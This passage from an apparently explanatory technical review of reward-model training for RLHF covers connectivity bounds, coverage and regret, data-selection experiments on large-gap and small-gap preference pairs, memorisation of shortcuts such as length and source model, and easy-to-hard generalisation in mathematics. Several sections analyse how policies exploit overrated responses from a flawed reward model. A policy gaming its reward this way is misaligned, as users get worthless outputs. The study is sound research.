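The two safety-oriented collections have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. SHP is more accurate than both despite having the smallest score gap, so the gap alone does not predict the order. Connectivity alone does not predict it either, because SHP has the highest connectivity but only the second-highest accuracy, and PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but is, if anything, slightly more accurate. Pukdee and colleagues explain the order by the two quantities together, but with only four collections, two quantities could have fitted many patterns.

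The gap column shows differences between the trained models' own scores, which partly reflect the models' confidence. The theorem instead uses true gaps on the test distribution, which are the same in every row because all four models are evaluated on the same test with the same labels.

The paper's formula gives a connectivity of 1 when the training and test distributions match, but the connectivity column lists about 0.0009 for training and testing on UltraFeedback. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Estimating the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix from 10,000 pairs would bias the estimate downwards, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

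Finally, the test labels came from another reward model, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a model related to the one that supplied the features, and any errors the two models share would not lower the scores. The results are encouraging for connectivity as a diagnostic, but they are weak evidence that it predicts how well people's judgements transfer.

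### Coverage of the best responses

Connectivity is a demanding standard because it covers every direction in which two reward models could differ, and finding a good policy can require less. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. But this measure scales the error in each direction by how much the training comparisons vary along it. If they don't vary at all in some direction, the weights can be badly wrong there without adding to the measured error.

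Their condition for finding a good policy concerns a single direction, u, which runs from the features of a reference response to the average features of the best policy's responses. The guaranteed limit on the loss of true reward is proportional to

√(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of feature differences in the training pairs. A small value means that the comparisons cover u well. In the mixture of 99% easy pairs and 1% hard ones, this comes to 1.0 if the best responses are better by 1 and longer by 3. If they are better by 1 and shorter by 2, it is 12.5. The same training data can therefore be adequate for one use and poor for another, and connectivity, at 0.016, reflects only the worst direction.

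The guarantee applies to a pessimistic policy, which judges itself by the lowest expected reward consistent with the comparisons. A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward has no such protection, as Zhu and colleagues prove with four responses to a single prompt:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

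The third feature in the construction is zero for every response. Labellers compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and response 2 with response 3 once. That single comparison is the only evidence about the first feature, which is harmful. Labellers prefer the worse response in that comparison about 27% of the time. When they do, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, losing at least 1 point of true reward.

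More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the first feature still appears in only one comparison. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. With a million comparisons, the reward model could predict nearly all the preferences correctly and still lead the policy to one of the two worst responses.

The comparisons covered the best response well, because responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, the one that makes response 4 good. The errors came from bad responses that the data barely covered. The pessimistic policy lowers its reward estimates for these responses, and its loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A policy that simply maximises estimated reward needs data covering every response it might choose, including the bad ones.

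### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy, or with some other good policy chosen as a benchmark. A low average error on the training distribution does not by itself guarantee low regret. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show what else is necessary:

error in a policy's expected reward ≤ coverage factor × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

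The coverage factor compares the policy's probability of giving each response with that response's probability in the training data. It is the root mean square of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the training distribution. The factor is 1 if the policy gives every response with the same probability as the training data, and infinite if the policy can give a response that could never have appeared there.

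Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one worthless response, with a true reward of 0, has a probability of 0.0001 in the training data. The reward model gives it a score of 1 and scores every other response correctly, the best of them at 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. About 0.02% of pairs drawn from the same distribution include the worthless response, so pairwise accuracy measured against the true rewards is at least 99.98%.

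A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the worthless response. Its coverage factor is 100, so the bound on its error is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The actual error is also 1, because the reward model predicts an expected reward of 1 and the true value is 0. The policy's regret is 0.9.

The guarantee is useful for a policy that stays close to the training data. If no response may become more than four times as likely as it was in the training data, the coverage factor is at most 2, and the error in the policy's expected reward is at most 0.02. A policy that maximises the learned reward within this limit falls at most 0.04 short of the best policy within the same limit, because the reward model may score the best policy up to 0.02 too low and the chosen one up to 0.02 too high. In this example the true shortfall would be far smaller, because the worthless response could reach a probability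 of only 0.0004.

New prompts can also increase the error. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage factor is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses. If these are 3 and 5, an error of 0.01 on the training distribution could grow to as much as 0.15.

The dependence on coverage is not an artefact of the proof. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that samples responses from a language model and uses a reward model to choose among them. They prove that some problem with the same mean squared error will leave the method with regret of at least

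¼ × coverage factor × √(mean squared error)

The coverage factor here is that of the good policy the method tries to match, and the result holds for factors of 4 or more. A better selection method can't remove this limit without more information about the reward.

Huang and colleagues find that increasing n in best-of-n selection has two opposing effects. The candidates are more likely to include a good response, but also more likely to include a rare one that the reward model overrates. The second effect contributes up to about √n × √(mean squared error) to the regret, and the researchers construct problems in which regret does grow at this rate. In the example above, the worthless response appears among 100 candidates about 1% of the time, and among 10,000 candidates about 63% of the time.

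High error doesn't imply high regret either. Adding 5 to every correct score gives a mean squared error of 25 but changes no ranking, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response has no regret. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be too cautious. Mean squared error is also hard to measure, because pairwise labels don't show the true reward of a response.

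### How far the bounds apply to large reward models

The simplest form of Pukdee and colleagues' theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the family of reward models contains the true reward. Without this assumption, the bound on test error gains terms that do not shrink with more data, and low connectivity magnifies one of them. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, an extra error term also remains no matter how many comparisons there are. They leave removing it as an open problem.

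The preferences also have to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that they do if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are produced independently. Developers break this independence when they make one response by editing the other, a common-sense way to build small-gap pairs. In a simulation with 131,072 training pairs, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the model and 6.6 points when they did not. So small-gap pairs made by editing might improve coverage but worsen the model's fit to the data.

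All the accuracy results also assume a fixed test distribution, so a floor calculated for the original policy's responses may not hold after training changes the policy. Tang and colleagues' coverage factor does change with the policy, but it has to be recalculated for each one.

The most serious limitation is that connectivity is a worst-case measure. It depends on the two reward models in the family that make the ratio smallest, even if training would never produce either of them. Enlarging the family can lower connectivity but never raise it. If a network is flexible enough to give any score to any new response, its connectivity is zero when the test includes responses that labellers never compared, and the floor disappears. The constants are also a problem, because with score differences of about 10, as in the four-collection experiment, the factor 1/c alone is about 22,000.

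Real reward models do much better than the worst case. Le and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer3 that transferred fairly well to UltraFeedback, although the bound would have guaranteed nothing for a fully flexible network. Pretraining and the training algorithm evidently rule out many of the reward models that the worst case allows, but none of these theorems describes which ones. Low connectivity means that the comparisons leave some distinction undetermined. A pretrained model may still get that distinction right, but checking this requires testing the model on pairs that contain the distinction.

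## Experiments on large-gap and small-gap pairs

In most experiments that vary the preference gap in the training data, large-gap pairs give better results. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026). They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and called a pair easy if the oracle scored its two responses far apart. They then trained three kinds of model on easier and harder pairs: reward models, policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs, and policies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

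Easier pairs consistently gave better models, especially when the base model was small, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full set, with a fifth of the compute. This is strong evidence against the view that easy data make bad reward models, but it applies to pairs that are easy because they differ greatly in quality. When an oracle scores the pairs, a large gap is by definition a real difference in quality, whereas a large measured gap in an ordinary dataset may partly reflect length or style.

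It is hard to vary the gap alone without an oracle. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of policy training, raised the minimum difference in rating between the two responses from one point to five, which reduced the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, but the average for rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92. The share of pairs in which a stronger "teacher" model had written the chosen response rose from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. Any of these changes could affect the trained model.

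### Reward models trained on large gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an initial reward model on human preferences from HH-RLHF. They defined each pair's gap as the absolute difference between the model's scores for the two responses. They then trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest gaps, and compared them with reward models trained on random subsets of the same size. The base models had 3 to 7 billion parameters.

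The researchers' Llama-2 reward models had similar accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, whichever way the researchers selected the training pairs. Models trained on the large-gap subsets did better on what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, which is the average probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response. Despite the measure's name, an overconfident model can score higher on it than a well-calibrated one. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. If all its score differences have a size of 1, it is 73% confident in each ranking, which is about right, and its calibrated accuracy is 59%. If they all have a size of 3, it is 95% confident, which is far too high, but its calibrated accuracy rises to 68%.

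The better evidence comes from policies trained against these reward models. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the chosen responses in the test set, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the policy won. For the subsets, the table gives the best result across all sizes tried.

| Base model | Reward model trained on all pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
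| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The last two columns show the best result from several subsets, which gives them an advantage over the full set's single result. Comparing the two kinds of subset is fairer, and the large-gap subsets scored 6 to 9 points higher. Results generally improved until Lin, Lu and colleagues had discarded 40% to 50% of the pairs, and then declined. They suspect that the reward model had begun to learn an oversimplified preference. Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps instead worked much worse, and produced reward models with less than 50% accuracy.

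Pukdee and colleagues, whose theorem separates gaps from coverage, later tested gaps of different sizes without label noise in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). They sampled N responses to each prompt and used the best as the chosen response and either the worst or a random one of the rest as the rejected response. A larger N therefore produces wider gaps. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, defined which response was better in both the training and test pairs, so every label was correct.

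The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and trained a linear scoring layer on top of an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When pairs were scarce, wider gaps helped considerably. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. When pairs were plentiful, N made little difference.

On synthetic data, where the test covered all possible responses evenly, small gaps worked better given enough training data. From 8,192 training pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. A large N concentrates the comparisons on the best responses and leaves the middling ones poorly covered. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that this mattered less on UltraFeedback because its test pairs were not spread evenly over the possible responses.

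They also kept N at 4 and changed the pool of responses they sampled from. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding more high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best mixture therefore depended on which distinctions the reward model had to make in the test.

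### Reward models trained on small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, present the main evidence for hard pairs. They measured the gap with a policy instead of a reward model. A policy trained by DPO has an implicit reward for each response:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

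where β is a positive constant. If training doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit gap is β × log 4.

Qi and colleagues used an existing DPO-trained Llama-3 policy to compute the implicit gap for every pair in four collections, and kept the 10% with the lowest gaps. They trained reward models from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested them on RewardBench. Each cell below gives accuracy after training on the lowest-gap 10%, a random 10% and all pairs, in that order.

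| Training collection | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard split | Reasoning split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 63.4 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 55.3 / 55.9 / 56.2 |
| Skywork | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 77.9 / 64.3 / 68.9 | 61.4 / 63.4 / 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 64.3 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 69.0 / 68.9 / 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 71.0 / 69.4 / 71.3 | 69.9 / 75.6 / 77.2 |

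The lowest-gap pairs beat a random sample overall on all four collections, but they beat the full set only on SHP. The largest gains were on Chat-Hard, the more difficult chat comparisons. On reasoning, the selected pairs did worse than the full set every time, by 22 points on Skywork. Most of that loss probably came from having less data, since a random 10% lost 20 points.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select pairs in which the policy favours the rejected response, however strongly, rather than pairs with gaps closest to zero. Lin, Lu and colleagues ignore the sign. If a model strongly disagrees with a label, the pair therefore counts as very hard by Qi and colleagues' method but easy by Lin, Lu and colleagues' method.

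### Policies trained directly on preferences

The remaining selection studies train policies with DPO, without a separate reward model. Their results are only indirect evidence about reward models, although DPO uses the same kind of loss, with implicit rewards in place of scores.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the response pairs in UltraFeedback into three groups by how far apart AI judges had rated the two responses. They trained a Llama-3-8B policy on 5,000 pairs from each group. Performance on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, fell as the gaps narrowed. The number of pairs can't explain the drop, because it was the same for each group.

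Part of the harm from close pairs may be specific to DPO. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. A reward model doesn't generate responses, so it can't fail in this way. Pang and colleagues found that the close pairs became useful when the policy learned to imitate the chosen responses. This suggests that many of those responses were good, even if comparing them with the rejected ones taught the policy little. A reward model can't learn from the chosen responses by imitating them.

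In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that pairs can be too difficult for a given model. To measure difficulty, they trained policies on half of the data and averaged the loss on each pair in the other half over three runs. They then trained four policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. The reward model ArmoRM compared their responses to 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. In AlpacaEval 2's own evaluation, training only on the easier half gave win rates 9% to 16% higher than standard DPO.

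These results conflict directly with those of Qi and colleagues. The DPO loss on a pair is highest when the signed implicit gap is lowest, so the two studies rank pairs by nearly the same formula, but Gao and colleagues discard the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep. Qi and colleagues also trained policies by DPO on UltraFeedback. Their hardest 10% of pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 18.41%, compared with 18.44% for the full set and 17.53% for a random 10%.

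They also compared their method with Gao and colleagues', which did worse on all four collections, for both reward models and policies. This may not have been a faithful test, because they kept only 10% of the pairs and described the method as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half the pairs for UltraFeedback, and their own account of the method doesn't match that description.

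### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Labels on small-gap pairs are less reliable. Lin, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 HH-RLHF training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time on the 20% with the smallest. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with pairs of summaries. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the pairs less accurately when human labellers had recorded lower confidence.

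Removing close pairs therefore removes many wrong labels, which would help even if accurately labelled close pairs were valuable. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because large gaps helped when pairs were scarce in Pukdee and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, where every label was correct.

Gao and colleagues also doubt that noise explains their results. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped when training reached them. But this test can detect noise only if most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. A high loss on a held-out pair means its label contradicts what the model learned from the rest of the data. The label may be a mistake, but it may also reflect a minority preference or an exception to a shortcut such as favouring longer answers. Filtering by loss could then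 remove the pairs that would teach the model not to rely on length.

**Model capacity.** Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes on increasing shares of the Argilla data, from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. This agrees with Wibisono and colleagues' finding that easy pairs help small models most.

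In two of their baselines, Lin, Li and colleagues trained reward models on different kinds of pairs. One used easy pairs, made by prompting a model for a good response and a bad one. The other used pairs of ordinary responses, from which the 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better. They then trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's responses with the base model's.

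| Base model | Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Deliberately good and bad responses | 83% | 87% | 77% |
| Gemma 2B | Two ordinary responses | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama-3 8B | Deliberately good and bad responses | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama-3 8B | Two ordinary responses | 88% | 90% | 85% |

With the smaller model, the two kinds of pair gave similar results except on summarisation. With the larger model, the harder pairs did better on all three tasks. The differences are small, and results varied by up to 4 points between runs, so this is only weak evidence for the capacity explanation. Capacity also cannot explain why Qi and colleagues' hardest pairs worked well for a reward model with only 2 billion parameters.

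A pair's gap can depend on the model used to measure it. *Less is More* (2025) compared score gaps from an external reward model with implicit gaps from policies trained by DPO. The two were weakly correlated, and some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative external ones. Implicit gaps from policies with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were closely similar, so the mismatch comes more from the type of model than from its size.

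Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that both gaps matter. An external gap estimates how far apart two responses should be, and an implicit gap estimates how far apart the policy already places them. Their measure of a pair's value is

size of the external gap − size of the implicit gap

A pair scores highly if a reward model gives its two answers clearly different scores and the policy has not yet learned that difference. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, a very high score for a mislabelled pair. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, which is below the average of about 1.3. The researchers trained Llama-3 and Gemma 2 policies on the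 40% of pairs that each measure ranked highest, and the combined measure gave the best results. If they are right, studies that select only for large external gaps or only for small implicit gaps may do better by combining the two. But this does not resolve the conflict between Gao and Qi, because both used implicit gaps.

The two studies used different policies to measure those gaps. Gao and colleagues trained their policies on the other half of the same collection, so a low gap marked a pair that was unusual for that collection. Qi and colleagues used a policy already trained on other data, so a low gap marked a pair that the policy could still learn from or one that was mislabelled. Neither study tested the effect of changing only the policy's source.

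Lin, Lu and colleagues measured reward-model accuracy on the collection that supplied their training pairs, and Pukdee and colleagues used UltraFeedback for both training and testing. Qi and colleagues got good results from training on hard pairs when they tested on RewardBench, which came from a different source than their training data. This might suggest that large gaps help on familiar data and small gaps help on unfamiliar data.

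However, when Lin, Lu and colleagues tested their Llama-2 reward models on questions unrelated to HH-RLHF, the models trained on large-gap pairs generally favoured sycophantic or otherwise risky responses less than those trained on random subsets did. The results varied considerably with the amount of data. To settle the question, we would need to train on equal numbers of large-gap and small-gap pairs and test the same reward models on both near and distant data.

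### Order without selection

Some studies train on easy pairs first and hard pairs later, an approach known as curriculum learning. Many also discard or replace pairs, which makes it unclear whether the order itself helped. When Gao and colleagues trained policies on only the easier pairs, random order worked about as well as order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest pairs.

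Order may matter more for reward models. Lin, Li and colleagues took pairs of ordinary responses and presented those with the largest gaps first, without changing how they sampled the pairs. When they measured the gaps with a reward model of the kind they were training, policies based on Gemma 2B won 90% of harmlessness comparisons, up from 83%, and 85% of summarisation comparisons, up from 80%. Their win rate on helpfulness rose by 2 points. With Llama-3 8B, the win rate again rose by 5 points on summarisation, but by only 1 point on each of the other two tasks. When a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model was used to measure the gaps for Llama-3 8B, the win rates on harmlessness and helpfulness both fell by 3 points. Starting with easy pairs can help, but not reliably, and here too the results depend on how difficulty is measured.

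### What reward models memorise

The selection studies show how well a model performs after training on a set of pairs, but not what it learned from each one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by comparing reward models that had seen a given pair with reward models that had not. For each pair, they calculated

counterfactual memorisation = (average P(chosen preferred) when the pair is in the training data) − (average P(chosen preferred) when it is not)

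Suppose reward models trained on a pair give the chosen response a probability of 0.95, and those trained without it give 0.70. The pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.25. Both sets of models rank the pair correctly, and training on it only raises the probability. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, memorisation is 0.40, and only the models trained on the pair rank it correctly.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, starting from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 models and left out for the other 5. They included or left out all of a user's pairs together, because otherwise a reward model could have learned a user's tastes from some pairs and applied them to the pairs left out.

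The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users in 38 countries. The responses to each user's opening prompt came from a pool of 21 language models. Users rated every response from 1 to 100, so each pair's gap is the difference between the user's two ratings. The second dataset, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from users in India and the United States. One language model generated all the responses, and users picked their favourite of four.

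Most pairs had high probabilities whether or not they were in the training data, and strong memorisation was rare. To find out what was associated with memorisation, the researchers described the responses with 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, and added information about the users and the dataset. They trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from the differences between its two responses. They then used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The table gives the average size of these contributions for four groups of features, where a larger number means more influence.

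| Feature group | PRISM: pair in training | PRISM: pair held out | PRISM: memorisation | COMMUNITY: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Not applicable |
| Size of the preference gap | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

On PRISM pairs in the training data, the probability the reward models gave the chosen response rose steadily with the gap. On held-out pairs it barely changed, except at the extremes. The models had therefore become confident about the large-gap pairs they had seen without getting much better at recognising new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because they argue that an ideal reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and memorise only subtle or controversial ones. They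 say the models memorise large-gap pairs because widening the score difference on them is a safe way to lower the training loss.

The strongest influence on memorisation in PRISM was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of particular language models. This shortcut works well within PRISM, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a generally favoured language model had written the rejected response, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen pairs. The shortcut gives a reward model no good basis for scoring responses from a language model outside those 21.

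COMMUNITY has only one response model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. Instead, they memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the subjects they discussed. But nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which suggests that the reward models had learned some trace of how the researchers collected the data.

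Length had more influence on held-out pairs than on training pairs, the opposite of the pattern for the gap in PRISM. The reward models predicted that longer and more complex responses would win, and had to memorise the exceptions. They also easily predicted that a response that did what the user asked would beat a refusal, and memorised cases where the refusal won. In a separate analysis of the base model's internal representations, the most memorised PRISM pairs often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

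### How far the memorisation results go

These results are correlational, and Verhoeven and colleagues say that establishing causes would require controlled changes to the reward models' internal representations. The features accounted for only 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. The held-out estimates are also noisy because only five reward models were trained without each pair.

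The base model was small, and training updated only a set of added weights, equal to about 2% of the total. Earlier work suggests that this method memorises less than full training. The researchers repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the new estimates correlated strongly with the original ones. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the smallest model, but both models are far smaller than the reward models that leading developers use.

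Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, which probably increased memorisation. Held-out accuracy peaked after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A developer who stopped at the peak would probably see less memorisation.

The PRISM loss also included the user's own gap. Meta introduced this term with Llama 2 to improve reward models on clearly separated pairs, and reported that it made them worse on pairs with similar responses. The term may therefore have caused some of the association between large gaps and confidence on training pairs. COMMUNITY's loss had no such term, and the association was stronger there, but its users gave no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate its gaps from how often different users picked each response to the same prompt.

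It is also doubtful that PRISM's large-gap pairs were easy. A PRISM gap measures how strongly one user preferred a response, not how many labellers would agree. A user might rate two responses 95 and 5 because of a political opinion that many others reject. Without information about the user, a reward model could not predict that preference and could fit the label only by memorising it. The gap had little influence on held-out pairs, as we would expect if many of the large gaps reflected personal opinions like this.

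### Higher average accuracy with the same faults

The memorisation results can be true even if training on large-gap pairs usually produces better reward models, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on a minority of pairs falls. Suppose the better response is longer in 80 of 100 test pairs and shorter in the other 20. One reward model ranks 72 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. A second, trained on pairs with larger gaps, ranks 76 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 correctly, for an accuracy of 82%.

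The second reward model scores higher on this test. But if the proportions were reversed, with the better response shorter in 80 pairs out of 100, the first would score 50% and the second 43%. Selecting training pairs by their effect on the original test would favour the reward model that relies more on length.

Singhal and colleagues' length experiment shows the same trade-off in real data. Removing the confidently ranked pairs made the reward models less dependent on length but also less accurate on the original collections.

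## Experiments that train on easy tasks and test on hard ones

A preference pair can also be easy because its prompt is easy. Developers have a reason to train on such prompts, because people can mark answers to easy problems reliably, while even experts make mistakes on hard ones. If a reward model trained on easy problems could also score answers to hard ones accurately, developers could use it to improve language models on problems that nobody can mark.

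A reward model trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. A student who could not find a difficult proof may still see that its fourth line divides by zero. Similarly, a reward model that has learned to penalise this mistake in school algebra might also penalise it in an olympiad solution.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

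Most of these experiments use mathematics, where two kinds of reward model are common. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution and learns from labels for whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step and learns from labels on those steps. Both usually learn from right-or-wrong labels instead of preference pairs, so their scores estimate the probability that a solution or step is correct.

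Human annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition problems. Math-Shepherd, another collection, uses automatic labels. A language model completes each partial solution several times, and the label reflects how often the completions reach the right answer.

To score a whole solution, developers combine the step scores, often by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If three steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the product is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.10, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

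### Reward models trained on levels 1 to 3

The main positive result comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024). They used MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3, with solutions and answers, and treated levels 4 and 5 as if nobody could mark them. Their mathematics models started from Llemma, which has versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters.

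They first used the reward models to choose among solutions. A policy generated many solutions to each problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its reward score. Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. Liu and colleagues reported an improvement of 8–10% on the harder problems.

In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length in metres. The most common answer was 36, with 139 votes, and the solution shown for it confused hours with seconds. The correct answer, 10, had 99 votes, but its solutions had a total reward of 23.7, compared with 11.3 for those ending in 36, so 10 won the weighted vote. Despite the problem's level 5 rating, noticing the mismatched units takes only elementary mathematics.

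Scoring steps instead of outcomes made surprisingly little difference. Process reward models were only slightly better on hard problems. With PRM800K's human labels, a model trained on both steps and outcomes did better than either. The outcome reward models had partly learned to judge steps anyway, since their scores agreed more with a process reward model's than with the final-answer labels they had trained on. Sun, Yu and colleagues also measured both skills directly, on sets where guessing would give 50%:

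| Labels used to train the reward model | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Steps | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Both | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The approach also worked for programming. A 34-billion-parameter policy solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it wrote a single program, and 10.7% when it wrote 16 and an outcome reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best one. On competition problems, the figures were 1% and 3%, a difference of two problems.

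### Reinforcement learning, and the comparison with all levels

Sun, Yu and colleagues then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train 7-billion-parameter policies against the process reward models. The table shows accuracy on levels 1–3, then on levels 4–5.

| Reinforcement learning setup | Models based on PRM800K | Models based on Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% / 12.2% | 44.1% / 14.9% |
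| Easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0% / 14.1% | 50.8% / 15.3% |
| All problems, rewarding correct final answers | 42.0% / 10.7% | 50.8% / 13.4% |
| All problems, with the easy-trained reward model and final answers for the easy problems only | 45.4% / 14.9% | 53.8% / 16.0% |

Using the easy-trained reward model produced better policies than using the correct answers to every problem. The best policy trained with the reward model scored 34.0% across all levels, compared with 31.4% for a model that had imitated solutions from all five levels and 33.0% for an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning.

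But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The accuracies imply that the test set contained about 262 hard problems. Reinforcement learning with the reward model therefore solved seven more of them in the PRM800K experiment and three more in the Math-Shepherd experiment. It solved two more in each than rewarding final answers on easy problems alone did.

Training on all levels was also a weak baseline. Giving the policy the answers to hard problems made it worse at them, perhaps because a correct final answer doesn't reliably show that the reasoning was sound. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found something similar for problems whose answers are difficult to verify. When a verifier checked the answers, policies trained on easy-to-verify problems scored 39.63 and those trained on hard-to-verify problems scored 35.67. The paper attributes the difference to more accurate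 rewards on the easy-to-verify problems. When a language model supplied the reward instead, policies trained on hard-to-verify problems did better, scoring 43.41 compared with 41.18.

Sun, Yu and colleagues made no comparison in which only the difficulty levels used to train the reward model changed. Their results show that a reward model trained on easy problems can be useful on harder ones, but not that it is as good as one trained on the harder problems.

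These models were also weak by current standards. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 solved 91.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a harder competition. Later research has therefore tested reward models on olympiad problems and subjects outside mathematics, and has re-examined how far language models themselves generalise from easy questions.

### Models that answer questions
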